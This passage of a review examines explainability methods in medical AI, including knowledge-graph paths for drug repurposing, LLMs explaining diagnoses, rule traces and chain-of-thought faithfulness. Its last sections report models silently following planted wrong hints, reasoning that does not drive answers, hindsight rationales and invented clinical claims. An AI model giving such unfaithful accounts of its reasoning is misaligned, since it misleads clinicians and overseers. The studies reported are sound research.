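Here hᵢ is the node's own list of numbers and Wᵣ is a table of weights for one type of link, such as disease–gene. Suppose a disease starts with the list (1, 0). Two genes send it the messages (0.2, 0.4) and (0.6, 0), which average to (0.4, 0.2), and one symptom sends (0, 0.5). Adding the average and the symptom's message to the starting list gives the disease's new list, (1.4, 0.7). After the next round, the list also contains information from nodes two links away.

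To score a drug for the disease, the model multiplies the drug's list, the disease's list and a third list for the relation "is a treatment for" entry by entry. It then adds the products and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. If the disease's list is (1.4, 0.7), the drug's is (0.5, 1) and the relation's is (1, 2), the total is 1.4 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 2 × 1 = 2.1, and the score is 1 / (1 + exp(−2.1)), or about 0.89.

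Rare diseases have few links and therefore receive few messages. TxGNN compensates by mixing in the numbers of similar diseases, meaning those that share genes, symptoms, environmental exposures or related diseases. The borrowed share is

c = 0.7 × exp(−0.7 × n) + 0.2

where n is the number of links. A disease without links takes 90% of its numbers from others, a disease with one link takes 55%, and even a well-studied disease takes 20%. This step crosses no link between the two diseases, so a path on the screen may leave out the similar disease that did most to produce the score.

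Borrowing seems to help. When the team hid every known drug for the test diseases, TxGNN's AUPRC for finding treatments was 19% higher than the next best method's. AUPRC summarises precision at every level of recall.

### Giving each link an importance

TxGNN's explanations come from GraphMask, a method that looks for links the trained model can do without. For every link, a small network reads the messages from the nodes at both ends and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Links above 0.5 stay open. GraphMask closes the others by replacing their messages with a constant list of numbers, which it learns for each type of link. Training has two conflicting aims:

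keep as few links open as possible, while (p̂ − p)² stays within β

p is the original prediction, p̂ is the prediction with some links closed, and β is the largest difference between the two that the team tolerates. All links start open, because closing them at random would change the predictions before training began.

On average, 14.9% of the links scored above 0.5, which is still more than half a million links in a graph of this size. To explain a prediction, the program displays the important links between the drug and the disease as paths. Users can adjust the threshold to see more or fewer links.

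The published formula calculates a link's importance from its type and the two nodes it joins, but not from the user's question, so the link between a sleeping pill and its receptor would have the same importance for every disease. GRAM's weights have the same limitation. Two predictions get different paths mainly because different links lie between the drug and the disease. Huang and colleagues tested the importance scores by removing links, but that test covers all the retained links together and can't confirm any single path.

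### Zolpidem and Kleefstra syndrome, link by link

Kleefstra syndrome is a rare genetic disorder that causes intellectual disability, delayed speech and often autism. TxGNN ranked zolpidem, a sleeping pill, as the best candidate for treating it, with a score of 0.917. The explanation consists of two paths:

- Kleefstra syndrome – EHMT1 – prefrontal cortex – GABRA1 – zolpidem
- Kleefstra syndrome – intellectual disability – autism susceptibility 1 – GABRA1 – zolpidem

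EHMT1 and GABRA1 are genes, and autism susceptibility 1 is an inherited predisposition to autism. PrimeKG takes its links from different kinds of source, so the links in one path rest on different evidence:

| Link | Source | What the link records |
|---|---|---|
| Kleefstra syndrome – EHMT1 | DisGeNET, a curated database of genes and diseases | Mutations in this gene cause the syndrome |
| EHMT1 – prefrontal cortex | Bgee, a database of gene activity | The gene is active in this part of the brain |
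| Prefrontal cortex – GABRA1 | Bgee | This gene is active there too |
| GABRA1 – zolpidem | DrugBank, a drug database | The drug interacts with the gene's protein, part of the GABA-A receptor |
| Kleefstra syndrome – intellectual disability | Human Phenotype Ontology | Patients can have this feature |
| Intellectual disability – autism susceptibility 1 | Human Phenotype Ontology | People with this predisposition can have it too |
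| Autism susceptibility 1 – GABRA1 | DisGeNET | Researchers have associated the gene with the condition |

The outer links of the first path are solid. Its middle links show only that EHMT1 and GABRA1 are active in the same region of the brain, where many other genes are also active, and not that EHMT1 affects GABRA1. *CellAwareGNN* (2026) notes that current medical graphs generally lack detail about cell types, so the path doesn't establish that the two genes are active in the same cells. The second path joins two conditions through a symptom that many unrelated disorders share.

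Neither path shows the direction of zolpidem's effect. The drug strengthens the calming effect of GABA-A receptors, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a sedative seems a poor choice for an underactive brain. They suggest that it might reduce susceptibility to autism and improve the function of the prefrontal cortex, but no link in either path stands for "reduces" or "improves". (Their text also names a different gene, GABRG2, which codes for another part of the same receptor.) The medical support comes from reports outside the graph that zolpidem has temporarily improved speech and alertness in some people with brain injuries or other neurological disorders. These reports make the idea worth investigating, but they would be equally good evidence if TxGNN had displayed some other path.

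### Choosing paths over other displays

GraphMask outputs a set of scored links, which a program can display in several ways. In *Extending the Nested Model for User-Centric XAI*, Wang, Huang and colleagues compared three displays while designing DrugExplorer, the tool from which TxGNN's display developed. One lists the most important neighbours of the drug and of the disease, another draws a small network around them, and the third shows separate paths.

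The team chose paths because they resemble the way an expert explains a drug. For example, ibuprofen relieves pain because it blocks COX, an enzyme the body needs to make prostaglandins, which are important in producing pain. The corresponding path is ibuprofen – COX – arachidonic acid pathway – pain. In a study with 12 medical professionals, participants judged predictions more accurately with paths than with lists of neighbours, and faster with paths than with either lists or small networks. One participant preferred the small network during the introduction but changed their mind after using all three types of explanation.

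A drug can have dozens of paths, so DrugExplorer groups them by meta-path, the sequence of node types along the path. Ibuprofen's path belongs to the group drug – protein – pathway – disease. Users see a grid with a column for each drug and a row for each meta-path, and can open or hide a group. The grouping lets an expert reject a whole kind of reasoning at once. One participant said that drug – protein – body part – protein – disease, the meta-path of the first zolpidem path, was "more like a correlation rather than a causation".

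Some participants also misread the display. Line thickness showed how much a link mattered to the model, but it was easy to mistake for the strength of the biological relation. Five people asked for more detail about the nodes and links, such as how a protein takes part in a pathway.

*Explainable AI for Estimating Pathogenicity of Genetic Variants Using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs* takes this need for detail further. In that paper, Abe, Tago and colleagues (2023) describe a system that estimates whether a change in a patient's DNA causes disease, using a graph of 15.6 billion triples. The underlying network can highlight the nodes that contributed most, but the team gives three reasons why this wouldn't satisfy physicians:

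- A node often means little alone. If "pathogenic" lights up, the physician needs to know which variant the label belongs to and which database it came from.
- The nodes that contributed most to the calculation may not be the ones physicians consider important, such as an entry in ClinVar, a public database of variants.
- Physicians read and write text, and rarely work with graphs.

The team therefore wrote rules, with physicians' input, that gather the nodes needed for one statement and turn them into a sentence. A typical sentence reports that 14 neighbouring variants are of a certain type and that ClinVar lists three of them as pathogenic. The system ranks the sentences by

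sigmoid(contribution × impact)

where contribution measures how much the node affected the network's output, impact is the importance that the team assigned to that type of node for physicians, and sigmoid squeezes the product into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose one node has a contribution of 0.2 and an impact of 5, and another has 0.6 and 1. The first scores 0.73 and the second 0.65, so the sentence about the first comes higher although the network relied on it a third as much. This makes the explanation more useful to read but less faithful.

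The network classified 94% of test variants correctly, compared with 93% for a random forest and 91% for a decision tree. However, the team trained one model to measure accuracy and another, with additional data from ClinVar, to produce explanations, so the explanatory sentences don't explain the model that achieved 94%. Abe and colleagues argue that each sentence is easier to verify than a decision tree's chain of conditions, but they didn't have physicians test this.

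### Rewarding an agent for good paths

TxGNN makes a prediction first and looks for paths afterwards. REx, which Nunes, Badreddine and Pesquita (2025), in *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs*, describe, trains a program to walk through the graph. This program, the agent, starts at a drug and at each step either follows a link or stops. It can use its current position, its starting point and the steps it has taken, but it isn't told which disease to reach. At the end it receives a reward:

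reward = fidelity × relevance

Fidelity here has a special meaning. It is 1 if the path ends at the right disease and 0 if it doesn't. Relevance is the average information content (IC) of the path, which the team calculates from how many links each node has:

IC = −log(links of the node / links in the graph)

In a graph with a million links, a gene with 10,000 of them has an information content of 4.6 and one with 10 has an information content of 11.5, using natural logarithms. The reward therefore steers the agent away from highly connected nodes. Nunes and colleagues want to avoid explanations like "sunitinib is a cancer drug, cancer drugs treat cancer, and renal cancer is a cancer", which are correct but give a scientist no insight. Trepan Reloaded instead favoured general concepts, because its readers needed simple trees.

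A drawback of counting links is that a gene may have few only because few people have studied it. The same concept may also appear as several similar nodes that divide its links among them. REx therefore groups similar nodes and counts links by group and by link type. It then keeps the path with the highest IC for each meta-path and merges these paths into a small network. It also adds the closest category shared by neighbouring nodes, using a cancer ontology and a chemical ontology.

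The team tested REx on three graphs and measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer, so a method that always ranked the right answer second would score 0.5. MINERVA is an earlier agent that is rewarded only for reaching the answer, and PoLo adds logical rules to it.

| Graph | REx | REx without relevance | PoLo | MINERVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
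| Hetionet (45,000 nodes) | 0.427 | 0.392 | 0.402 | 0.370 |
| PrimeKG (130,000 nodes) | 0.376 | 0.376 | 0.344 | 0.359 |
| OREGANO (98,000 nodes) | 0.278 | 0.244 | 0.259 | 0.220 |

REx did best on all three, but the relevance term made no difference on PrimeKG. Part of the gain on every graph came from a rule that ends the walk as soon as the agent reaches the right disease. If the rule also operates during testing, it helps the agent by stopping it at the correct answer, and that part of the gain would be little evidence of better paths.

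These scores measure whether the agent reaches its destination, so Nunes and colleagues also examined the paths it took. Eight types of path on Hetionet matched types that earlier research had identified as useful for repurposing, and most of the others were close variants. (The paper counts 12 types in all, although its breakdown adds up to 13.) Two life-science graduates compared ten of REx's explanations with MINERVA's and preferred REx's each time. But many of the paths don't describe a mechanism. On Hetionet, REx preferred paths through shared side effects, and on PrimeKG it produced many that consist only of drugs and the diseases they treat. Such a path amounts to "this drug treats a similar disease", which may be a good reason to try the drug but doesn't explain how it would work.

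REx's path is the route its agent took to its answer, so it is more closely connected to the prediction than a path that another program finds later. Nunes and colleagues also suggest using REx to support hypotheses from other sources. The path could then justify the hypothesis but couldn't explain why another model proposed it.

### Comparing paths with known mechanisms

Researchers need examples of correct explanations to judge many paths like these. In *DrugMechDB*, Gonzalez-Cavazos, Tanska and colleagues (2023) provide 5,666 hand-made paths that explain 4,583 uses of existing drugs. Curators started from written descriptions of how each drug works, mostly in DrugBank and a similar database, and turned them into chains of nodes and links. They kept the steps in causal order, which PrimeKG's links lack, and left out details that didn't help explain the drug's action. When a drug acts in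 several ways at once, its path branches.

A model's path can differ from the one in DrugMechDB for several reasons, one of which is that the model can't show a link its graph lacks. DrugMechDB's curators checked 10,184 distinct associations against another large medical graph and found only 28.71% of them there. For links between one biological process and another, which are common in the mechanisms, they found only 0.38%.

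Path length also limits the comparison. *KGML-xDTD* describes a system whose paths have at most three links. An earlier version of DrugMechDB covered 3,327 drug–disease pairs, but only 472 had a matching three-link path in the system's graph. *Generating explainable hypotheses for drug repurposing with graph neural networks* (2026) used only the 464 of 4,846 curated explanations that had at most four nodes, and adapted some of them because its graph lacked the links. These results apply to short, well-documented mechanisms, but diseases without a treatment often have poorly understood ones.

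DrugMechDB also doesn't establish which mechanism is right. Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues say that the choice of steps is partly subjective and that the literature can describe several mechanisms for one drug. A match with DrugMechDB is evidence that a path is plausible, but not that it faithfully explains how the model made its prediction.

### Where paths break down

A path between a drug and a disease is easy to find. PrimeKG has about 4.05 million links and 129,375 nodes, so a node has 63 neighbours on average. If those neighbours never overlapped, three steps from a typical node would lead to about 250,000 nodes, nearly twice as many as the graph contains. Real neighbourhoods overlap heavily, but most pairs are still connected by many short paths. REx found an average of 12 relevant paths for each drug-disease pair in Hetionet. The existence of a path therefore explains little, and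 an explanation depends on the method used to pick one path from many.

Heavily connected nodes make this worse. Well-studied genes, which also inflated the scores in P-NET, have links to many diseases and turn up in paths for all of them. Links between genes and body parts are also very common, and make up 37.5% of PrimeKG. Researchers can reward specific nodes, as REx does, or use degree-weighted path counts, which give less weight to paths through nodes with many links. Both corrections can also penalise a gene that really is central to a disease.

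Another problem is that one type of link can cover several relations. PrimeKG combines four of DrugBank's lists under "drug–protein": the proteins a drug acts on, the enzymes that break it down, and the carriers and transporters that move it around the body. TxGNN recommended tretinoin, an acne drug, for Ehlers–Danlos syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue. One of its paths reaches the drug through albumin, a protein that carries tretinoin and many other drugs in the blood.

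DrugExplorer has a similar example for Alzheimer's disease. It joins repaglinide, a diabetes drug, to ibuprofen through the protein CYP2C8, and ibuprofen to Alzheimer's through another protein. CYP2C8 is a liver enzyme that breaks down both drugs, though Wang and colleagues treat it as a shared target. Being broken down by the same enzyme is not evidence that repaglinide affects the brain, so the path is no reason to expect the drug to work, even though every link in it is true.

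Leaving out the direction of a graph's edges can even reverse the conclusion. In *Bridging the computational-experimental gap*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that CompGCN, another graph neural network, ranked the sedative phenobarbital highly for Alzheimer's disease, although they describe its action as opposite to that of existing Alzheimer's drugs. The undirected graph recorded that the drug and the disease shared connections, but not whether the drug would improve or worsen the disease.

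Sometimes the model itself relies on a poor reason. In *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) note that graph neural networks can learn shortcuts, links that correlate with the right answer without causing it. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned that an antidepressant treats depression. It can easily suggest the drug for obsessive–compulsive disorder, because the same drugs often treat both. An explanation that exposes such a shortcut is useful even though it contains no mechanism. In Younesian and colleagues' method, a person marks the faulty links in the explanations, and the method trains the network to stop relying on them. To save effort, it shows people the explanations most likely to contain shortcuts.

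### Later tests of TxGNN

A convincing path has little value if the prediction is wrong. Huang and colleagues tested TxGNN on ten drug approvals that came after its data ended, and it placed two of the new drugs in the top 5% of its rankings for the disease, a group of about 400 drugs. In the records of 1.27 million patients in New York, doctors had prescribed TxGNN's top candidates for a disease more often than its low-ranked ones. Its rankings therefore agree with what doctors already try, but this doesn't show that the drugs work.

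Li and colleagues compared TxGNN with CompGCN and a simpler model based on degree-weighted path counts. All three used PrimeKG to propose 30 drugs for Alzheimer's disease, and their lists hardly overlapped. More than half of TxGNN's candidates were drugs for Parkinson's disease and other nervous-system disorders, as one would expect from a model that uses information from similar diseases. Li and colleagues consider this an advantage because these drugs have known safety records, but they warn that it can narrow the search to well-studied conditions.

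For 13 of TxGNN's 30 drugs, the team found no published research on Alzheimer's, compared with 8 for CompGCN and 7 for the simpler model. Those drugs could be new ideas or mistakes. A language model that read the available abstracts picked out 15 of the 90 candidates as promising, five of them from TxGNN. In records of Alzheimer's patients, none of these five had a statistically significant protective effect, and two, apomorphine and pimavanserin, were associated with significantly worse outcomes. This is weak evidence of harm, because doctors give both drugs to people with Parkinson's disease, who may have been sicker to begin with. CompGCN's list did include memantine, an approved Alzheimer's drug, which had a clear protective association.

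Measured accuracy also depends on the choice of test cases. *Benchmarking the impact of data leakage* (2026) tests other link-prediction models on randomly withheld links and on a separate set of drugs for rare diseases. One model, RESCAL, had the right answer among its top ten in 46% of the random cases but only 3.1% of the rare-disease cases. TxGNN's developers anticipated part of this problem. In their strictest tests, they removed all treatments for a whole area of medicine, along with most of the other links of its diseases. BioPathNet's developers adopted the same test in 2026 for their model, which reasons over paths. This test is closer to the situation of a rare disease, but the answers still come from the same graph as the training data.

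## Language models that explain themselves with a knowledge graph

Since physicians rarely work with graphs, several research groups pass knowledge-graph paths to a large language model, which writes a diagnosis and the reasons for it in ordinary sentences. The groups also hope that facts from a graph will stop the model from inventing medical claims.

Most of these systems follow the same steps:

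1. A program finds the medical concepts in the patient's record.
2. It collects the part of the knowledge graph around those concepts, called a subgraph.
3. It scores the paths in the subgraph and keeps the best ones.
4. It adds these paths to the model's prompt or uses them to prepare training examples.
5. The model writes a diagnosis with reasons.

Adding outside information to a prompt in this way is called retrieval-augmented generation. An error in step 1 carries through to the end, as when DR.KNOWS started a path from "drug allergy" for a patient who had no drug allergy. In step 5, nothing forces the model to use the paths, so it may reach the diagnosis from what it learned in training and use the paths only to justify it.

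### How DR.KNOWS chooses paths

DR.KNOWS searches the SNOMED CT part of UMLS. A physician reduced its 270 link types to 107, keeping "causative agent of", for example, and removing "inverse isa", which leads from a general concept to its more specific kinds. This makes the search manageable, but it also means one person decided which kinds of reasoning the system can show.

If a note mentions fever, cough and sepsis, the program fetches each concept's direct neighbours in the knowledge graph. SapBERT, a language model trained to recognise medical synonyms, turns each concept's name into a list of numbers, and a graph neural network combines that list with those of neighbouring concepts, much as in TxGNN. Concepts that rarely lead to a diagnosis, such as "recent", get less weight.

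The program then compares each path with the note. If x is the list of numbers for the note and p is the list for the path, it builds

H = [x; p; x − p; x ⊙ p]

where the semicolons join lists end to end and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If x is (1, 0.5) and p is (0.8, 0.5), the difference is (0.2, 0) and the product is (0.8, 0.25). The difference helps the network notice where a path conflicts with the note, and the product helps it notice where they agree. The program builds a similar list from the path and the patient's concepts, and an attention network turns the two into a score. Another version calculates its score from a single sum over all three lists:

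Σ xₐ · v_b · p_c · W_abc

Here v is the list for the patient's concepts and W is a table of weights the model learns. This version had the higher F1 at its best setting.

The program keeps the highest-scoring neighbours and repeats the process from them. In the example, the second step leads to "pneumonia and influenza" and "respiratory distress syndrome". If no neighbour is suitable, the path loops back to its own concept and adds nothing to the note.

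In training, a path succeeds if it ends at a diagnosis in the doctor's plan. The training doesn't check whether the links in between are good medical reasons, so a path can succeed even if it includes an irrelevant link.

On the intensive-care notes, the best version found 37% of the correct diagnoses, and 19% of its proposals were correct. The simple extractor that lists every concept in the note found 57% of the correct diagnoses, but only 14% of its proposals were correct. Gao and colleagues scored only diagnoses within two links of a concept in the note, so these figures leave out diagnoses the search could not have reached.

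### What changed when the models received the paths

Gao and colleagues gave the paths to two kinds of language model. They trained several versions of T5, a fairly small model from Google, on annotated notes. They also used GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, without further training, and prompted it for the top three direct and indirect diagnoses and an explanation. In the prompt, they wrote each path as concepts joined by arrows, which had worked better than sentences in early trials.

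The table gives two scores out of 100. Concept F1 compares the medical concepts in the model's diagnoses with those in the doctor's. ROUGE-L measures shared wording, using the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts.

| Model | Concept F1 without paths | Concept F1 with paths | ROUGE-L without paths | ROUGE-L with paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 26.2 | 27.8 | 29.1 | 30.7 |
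| T5 trained on hospital notes | 19.6 | 23.2 | 25.8 | 26.0 |
| ChatGPT, no examples in the prompt | 16.0 | 18.2 | 19.8 | 15.5 |
| ChatGPT, five examples in the prompt | 21.0 | 26.0 | 21.2 | 25.4 |

The paths raised concept F1 in every case. Without examples, ChatGPT's concepts improved but its wording became less like the doctors', perhaps because it copied terms from the graph. With five examples it gained the most, but it still did no better than ordinary T5 without paths. Small differences in this table are uncertain. For example, the published confidence interval for ChatGPT's ROUGE-L of 25.43 is 23.53 to 25.35, which excludes the score itself.

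T5 had the best scores but didn't produce the reasons that the prompt asked for, so only ChatGPT, the weaker model, explained its diagnoses. ChatGPT didn't always use the knowledge graph paths it received. In one case, it left out cirrhosis of the liver, a correct diagnosis that one of the paths led to. In another case, most of the paths looped back to concepts already in the note, and the others led to a scrotal hernia and a chronic excess of white blood cells, which were irrelevant to the patient.

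### Training on reasons written in hindsight

A knowledge graph can also help produce training data. In *Knowledge Graph Augmented Large Language Models for Disease Prediction*, Wang, Vinh and colleagues (2025) used PrimeKG to teach small models to write reasons for their predictions. The models read the ICD-9 codes from one hospital visit in MIMIC-III and predict whether each of ten diseases, such as pneumonia or chronic kidney disease, will appear at the next visit.

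The team matched codes to PrimeKG by exact name or similar meaning, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o check the matches. Only 1,513 of the 7,423 codes matched, so about four-fifths of them can't start a path. For each disease, GPT-4o picked the eight most relevant codes. A program found the shortest paths from these codes to the disease, and GPT-4o kept up to five. The paths are chosen for each disease, so two patients with very different records get the same paths for pneumonia. A patient's record only determines which of the eight codes are present.

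GPT-4o then wrote the reasoning for the training examples. It received the patient's codes, the paths and the correct answer, with instructions to reason as if it didn't know the answer and not to mention it. The team kept the texts whose conclusion matched the real outcome and trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma (7 billion) on them.

The annotators in the melanoma study also knew the diagnosis before they chose the signs, but here the answer was a future outcome. GPT-4o could be given the fact that a patient would have pneumonia at the next visit, then pick out codes in the record that made it look foreseeable. A model trained on such texts may learn to give confident reasons for outcomes that nobody could have predicted from the record. The title of *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), an audit of medical models trained on a larger model's reasoning, describes the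 danger that accuracy improves while reasoning gets worse.

With 1,000 training visits, Llama reached an AUC of 0.70, and logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted inputs, reached 0.69. With 400 visits, both scored 0.67. Llama's F1 was much higher (0.41 against 0.12 with 1,000 visits), but F1 depends on the cut-off for a positive prediction, which the team fixed at 0.5 for every method. Logistic regression might have found many more of the sick patients with a lower cut-off.

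The team also trained Llama without the graph and without discarding the texts that reached the wrong conclusion:

| Training texts (1,000 visits) | AUC | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With paths, wrong conclusions removed | 0.700 | 0.854 | 0.406 |
| Without paths, wrong conclusions removed | 0.664 | 0.861 | 0.436 |
| With paths, wrong conclusions kept | 0.659 | 0.849 | 0.402 |

The graph improved the ranking of patients but slightly lowered accuracy and F1. Wang and colleagues report a single result for each version, so chance may explain part of these differences.

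They then applied the trained models to 36,611 patients with type 2 diabetes at another institution, to predict heart disease or stroke within a year. Training raised Llama's accuracy from 0.40 to 0.75–0.77, but its AUC only rose from 0.517 to 0.518–0.535, where 0.5 is chance. Gemma's AUC was 0.50 or lower after training. The training had mostly made the models less likely to predict disease, and Wang and colleagues likewise attribute the gain in accuracy to a changed decision rule. In this test, the models wrote patient-specific reasons for predictions that hardly distinguished patients who fell ill from those who didn't.

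### Explanations written after the prediction

*Beyond Traditional Diagnostics* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes KPI, a system that predicts a disease from patients' own descriptions of their symptoms and details such as age and sex. It uses 30,739 records from Haodf, a Chinese online medical consultation platform, in six groups ranging from lung cancer to the common cold.

KPI builds its own graph. A language model, GLM-4 Flash, reads descriptions of diseases and extracts triples, and a program merges concepts and relations with similar meanings. A graph neural network then gives each disease a list of numbers, called a prototype. A separate network turns the patient's text and details into a list of the same length, and KPI predicts the disease with the most similar prototype. Training minimises

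−log [exp(s⁺/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)]

where s⁺ is the patient's similarity to the correct disease, sⱼ is the similarity to disease j, and τ sets how strongly small differences count. Suppose there are three diseases with similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and τ is 0.2. If the first disease is correct, the fraction is 0.87 and the loss is 0.14. If the second is correct, the fraction is 0.12 and the loss is 2.1, so training moves the patient's numbers towards the second prototype.

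A further training term pulls the patient's numbers towards those calculated from the subgraph around the correct disease. The correct disease is unknown for a new patient, so KPI skips this calculation and compares the patient's numbers directly with the prototypes. After predicting a disease, KPI fetches the subgraph around it, weights the concepts by their relevance to the patient's words, and prompts GLM-4 Flash to explain the prediction in under 50 words.

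The graph helped to shape the predictive model, but the explanation is still post hoc, because the patient's subgraph played no part in the prediction and a different model, GLM-4 Flash, writes the text. GLM-4 Flash is given facts centred on the predicted disease and told to justify the prediction, so it will probably write a fluent justification even when the prediction is wrong.

In the paper's example, a patient describes a stuffy nose, cough, sore throat, fever and phlegm. KPI predicts pneumonia, and its explanation relies partly on the graph's link between pneumonia and chronic lung diseases such as COPD. The quoted part of the patient's message mentions no chronic lung disease.

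KPI ranked the right disease first for 92% of patients in the lung cancer group and 88% in the common cold group, compared with 61% and 10% for PoMP, an earlier method for the same task. In the common cold group, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was not trained on these data, ranked the right disease first for 62% of patients, but had it in its top ten slightly more often than KPI (94% against 92%).

Zhao and colleagues measured the graph's contribution by replacing the prototypes' starting values with random numbers. The share of correct first choices fell from 89% to 80% for lung cancer and from 76% to 63% for diabetes. It barely changed for colds and rose slightly for depression and coronary heart disease. The full system's score for coronary heart disease was 68% in the main comparison but 57% in this one, so the smaller differences mean little.

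### Adding the ontology to the prediction as well

*NEURON* uses SNOMED CT in both the prediction and the explanation. It predicts which patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital, using 13,659 intensive-care stays from the MIMIC-IV database. The basic models use 18 features, such as age, heart rate and urine output. The clinical features come from the first 24 hours.

The team then added two kinds of ontology feature. One comes from Node2Vec, a method that gives concepts similar numbers if they lie close together in the "is a" hierarchy. A weighted average over the patient's concepts produces 32 numbers per hospital admission. The other is a count of the patient's concepts in each of a set of broad SNOMED CT categories. The table gives the AUC of four kinds of model:

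| Model | 18 features | With Node2Vec numbers | With category counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Simple neural network | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Support vector machine | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Autoencoder | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The full version did significantly better than the basic one for all four, but the hierarchy may not be the reason. The SNOMED CT features add the patient's other diagnoses along with the ontology, and the 18 features don't include those diagnoses. Testing a model with the same diagnoses as plain codes would show how much the hierarchy itself contributes. The diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV also cover the whole stay, so if the patient's concepts came from them, some may record complications that developed after the first day. The ontology also didn't help XGBoost find more of the patients who died. At the team's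 cut-off, it identified 18% of them with the ontology and 20% without.

The explanation draws on SHAP values, SNOMED CT concepts, the patient's notes and a hand-made table of clinical thresholds. None of the 32 Node2Vec numbers has a medical meaning, so the program adds up their SHAP values and treats them as one factor. The explanation can show that this factor mattered but not what it represents, so part of the improvement in AUC remains unexplained.

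Ordinary code writes the sections that list the main factors and the patient's measurements, to limit invented content. Qwen 2.5, a language model with 14 billion parameters, then writes a summary, but it still added claims that its input didn't support. In some runs, a smaller model, Gemma 3, wrote that a patient was receiving the heart drugs dobutamine and dopamine when the record showed they weren't.

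The texts mentioned features that made up 94% of the relevant SHAP total, but this total excludes the Node2Vec factor. They gave the correct name, value and direction for 72% of the factors they should have covered. The paper reports high marks for usefulness and plausibility, but another language model gave those marks, not clinicians.

### Text that follows a rule trace

MYCIN, one of the best-known early expert systems, avoided the gap between prediction and explanation. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built it at Stanford in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and recommend antibiotics, using several hundred if-then rules from specialists. According to one rule, if bacteria had entered the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile site, and the infection probably began in the gut, then there was suggestive evidence (strength 0.7) that the organism was *Bacteroides*.

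When MYCIN asked a question, a doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. Typing HOW showed the rules behind a conclusion. These explanations were faithful because they showed the rules the program had used.

A rule can accurately show how a program reached its advice and still leave out the medical reason. William Clancey, who later worked on MYCIN, used the example of a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The program could display the rule but had no record that the drug stains growing teeth. A knowledge graph could supply that fact, but it would explain why specialists wrote the rule, not how the program reached its advice.

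Das, Sil and Sarkar (2026), in *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning*, return to this approach. Their program starts from the output of an existing system that compares patients with graphs of dengue, malaria and influenza. It records three separate things about each piece of evidence: whether anyone measured it, how completely the graph can represent it, and how well it matches the disease. Rules then turn these facts into statements. In simplified form:

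- If someone measured an important feature and it matches the disease at least partly, record it as activated evidence.
- If nobody measured a feature that is critical for the diagnosis, record the evidence as incomplete.
- If the evidence is incomplete and an approved list contains a suitable test, recommend that test.

One patient with possible dengue had thickened blood, a sign that fluid is leaking from the vessels, and slightly low platelets. Both matched the disease. The patient's white-cell findings did not match, but the program kept them as measured evidence rather than treating them as missing. Nobody had tested for NS1, a dengue virus protein. The program can recommend that test because it is on the approved list, and the trace cites both the missing evidence and the list.

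When Das and colleagues deliberately treated unmatched and partly represented evidence as missing, the recommendations changed in 20 of 90 traces. Each trace covered one patient and one disease. In ten dengue traces, the program no longer took the thickened blood into account and recommended fluids and rest instead of an urgent review.

The team's audit covered 11,289 patients from public datasets, each assessed for all three diseases, and 1,715,928 rows of evidence:

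| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Scores in the explanations match the original system's scores | 203,202 of 203,202 |
| Each row of evidence leads back to a source file | 1,715,928 of 1,715,928 |
| The records agree on whether evidence was available | 1,703,811 of 1,715,928 (99.29%) |
| A checking program detects deliberately damaged traces | 450 of 450 |
| It accepts undamaged traces | 90 of 90 |

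All 12,117 disagreements came from five repeated mismatches in how two parts of the system label missing data. The paper says these results show that the system can be audited, not that it is clinically correct ("traceability enables rule inspection, not clinical validation"). A medically wrong rule would also pass the checks if the program applied it consistently. The two clinicians on the team reviewed the recommendations but not the rest of the system. The trace takes the original system's disease scores as given.

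Fixed code writes the reports, not a language model. Das and colleagues propose that a language model could rephrase them, stating only what the trace supports, but they haven't tested whether a model would follow that rule. The work on NEURON suggests that prompt instructions would not be enough to enforce it.

### Are the written reasons the model's reasons?

Researchers often ask a language model to write out its steps before its answer, a practice called chain-of-thought. The steps can look like a rule trace, but the model may not depend on them. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues tested this in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) on three leading models of 2025, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam.

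In one experiment, researchers blanked out one reasoning step at a time and ran the model again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. This is weak evidence that the reasons were false, because several findings can each be enough to support a diagnosis, like the two infections in the sepsis example.

Their other main experiment added a line to the question such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, the models chose the suggested option in 74–85% of cases, although they had answered 86–92% of the questions correctly without hints. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. When a model didn't mention the hint, a reader would have seen a medical argument for the wrong answer with no sign of where that answer came from.

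In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead edited clinically meaningful details in the questions, for example by reversing a negation, changing the patient's age or swapping "acute" for "chronic". In 72.9% of cases, the model's reasoning didn't mention the change and its answer stayed the same. When a question about preventing acute mountain sickness became one about chronic mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 still reasoned about the acute kind and answered with the same drug. The team also found that damaging the written reasoning left accuracy unchanged, and that the models did just as well without writing any.

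The 72.9% figure probably overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. If a patient's age doesn't affect the right answer, a sound explanation needn't mention it. The mountain sickness case is a clearer fault because the reasoning misstates the question. The result also comes mostly from small open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For the study's three commercial models, only the answers were available, not the reasoning text.

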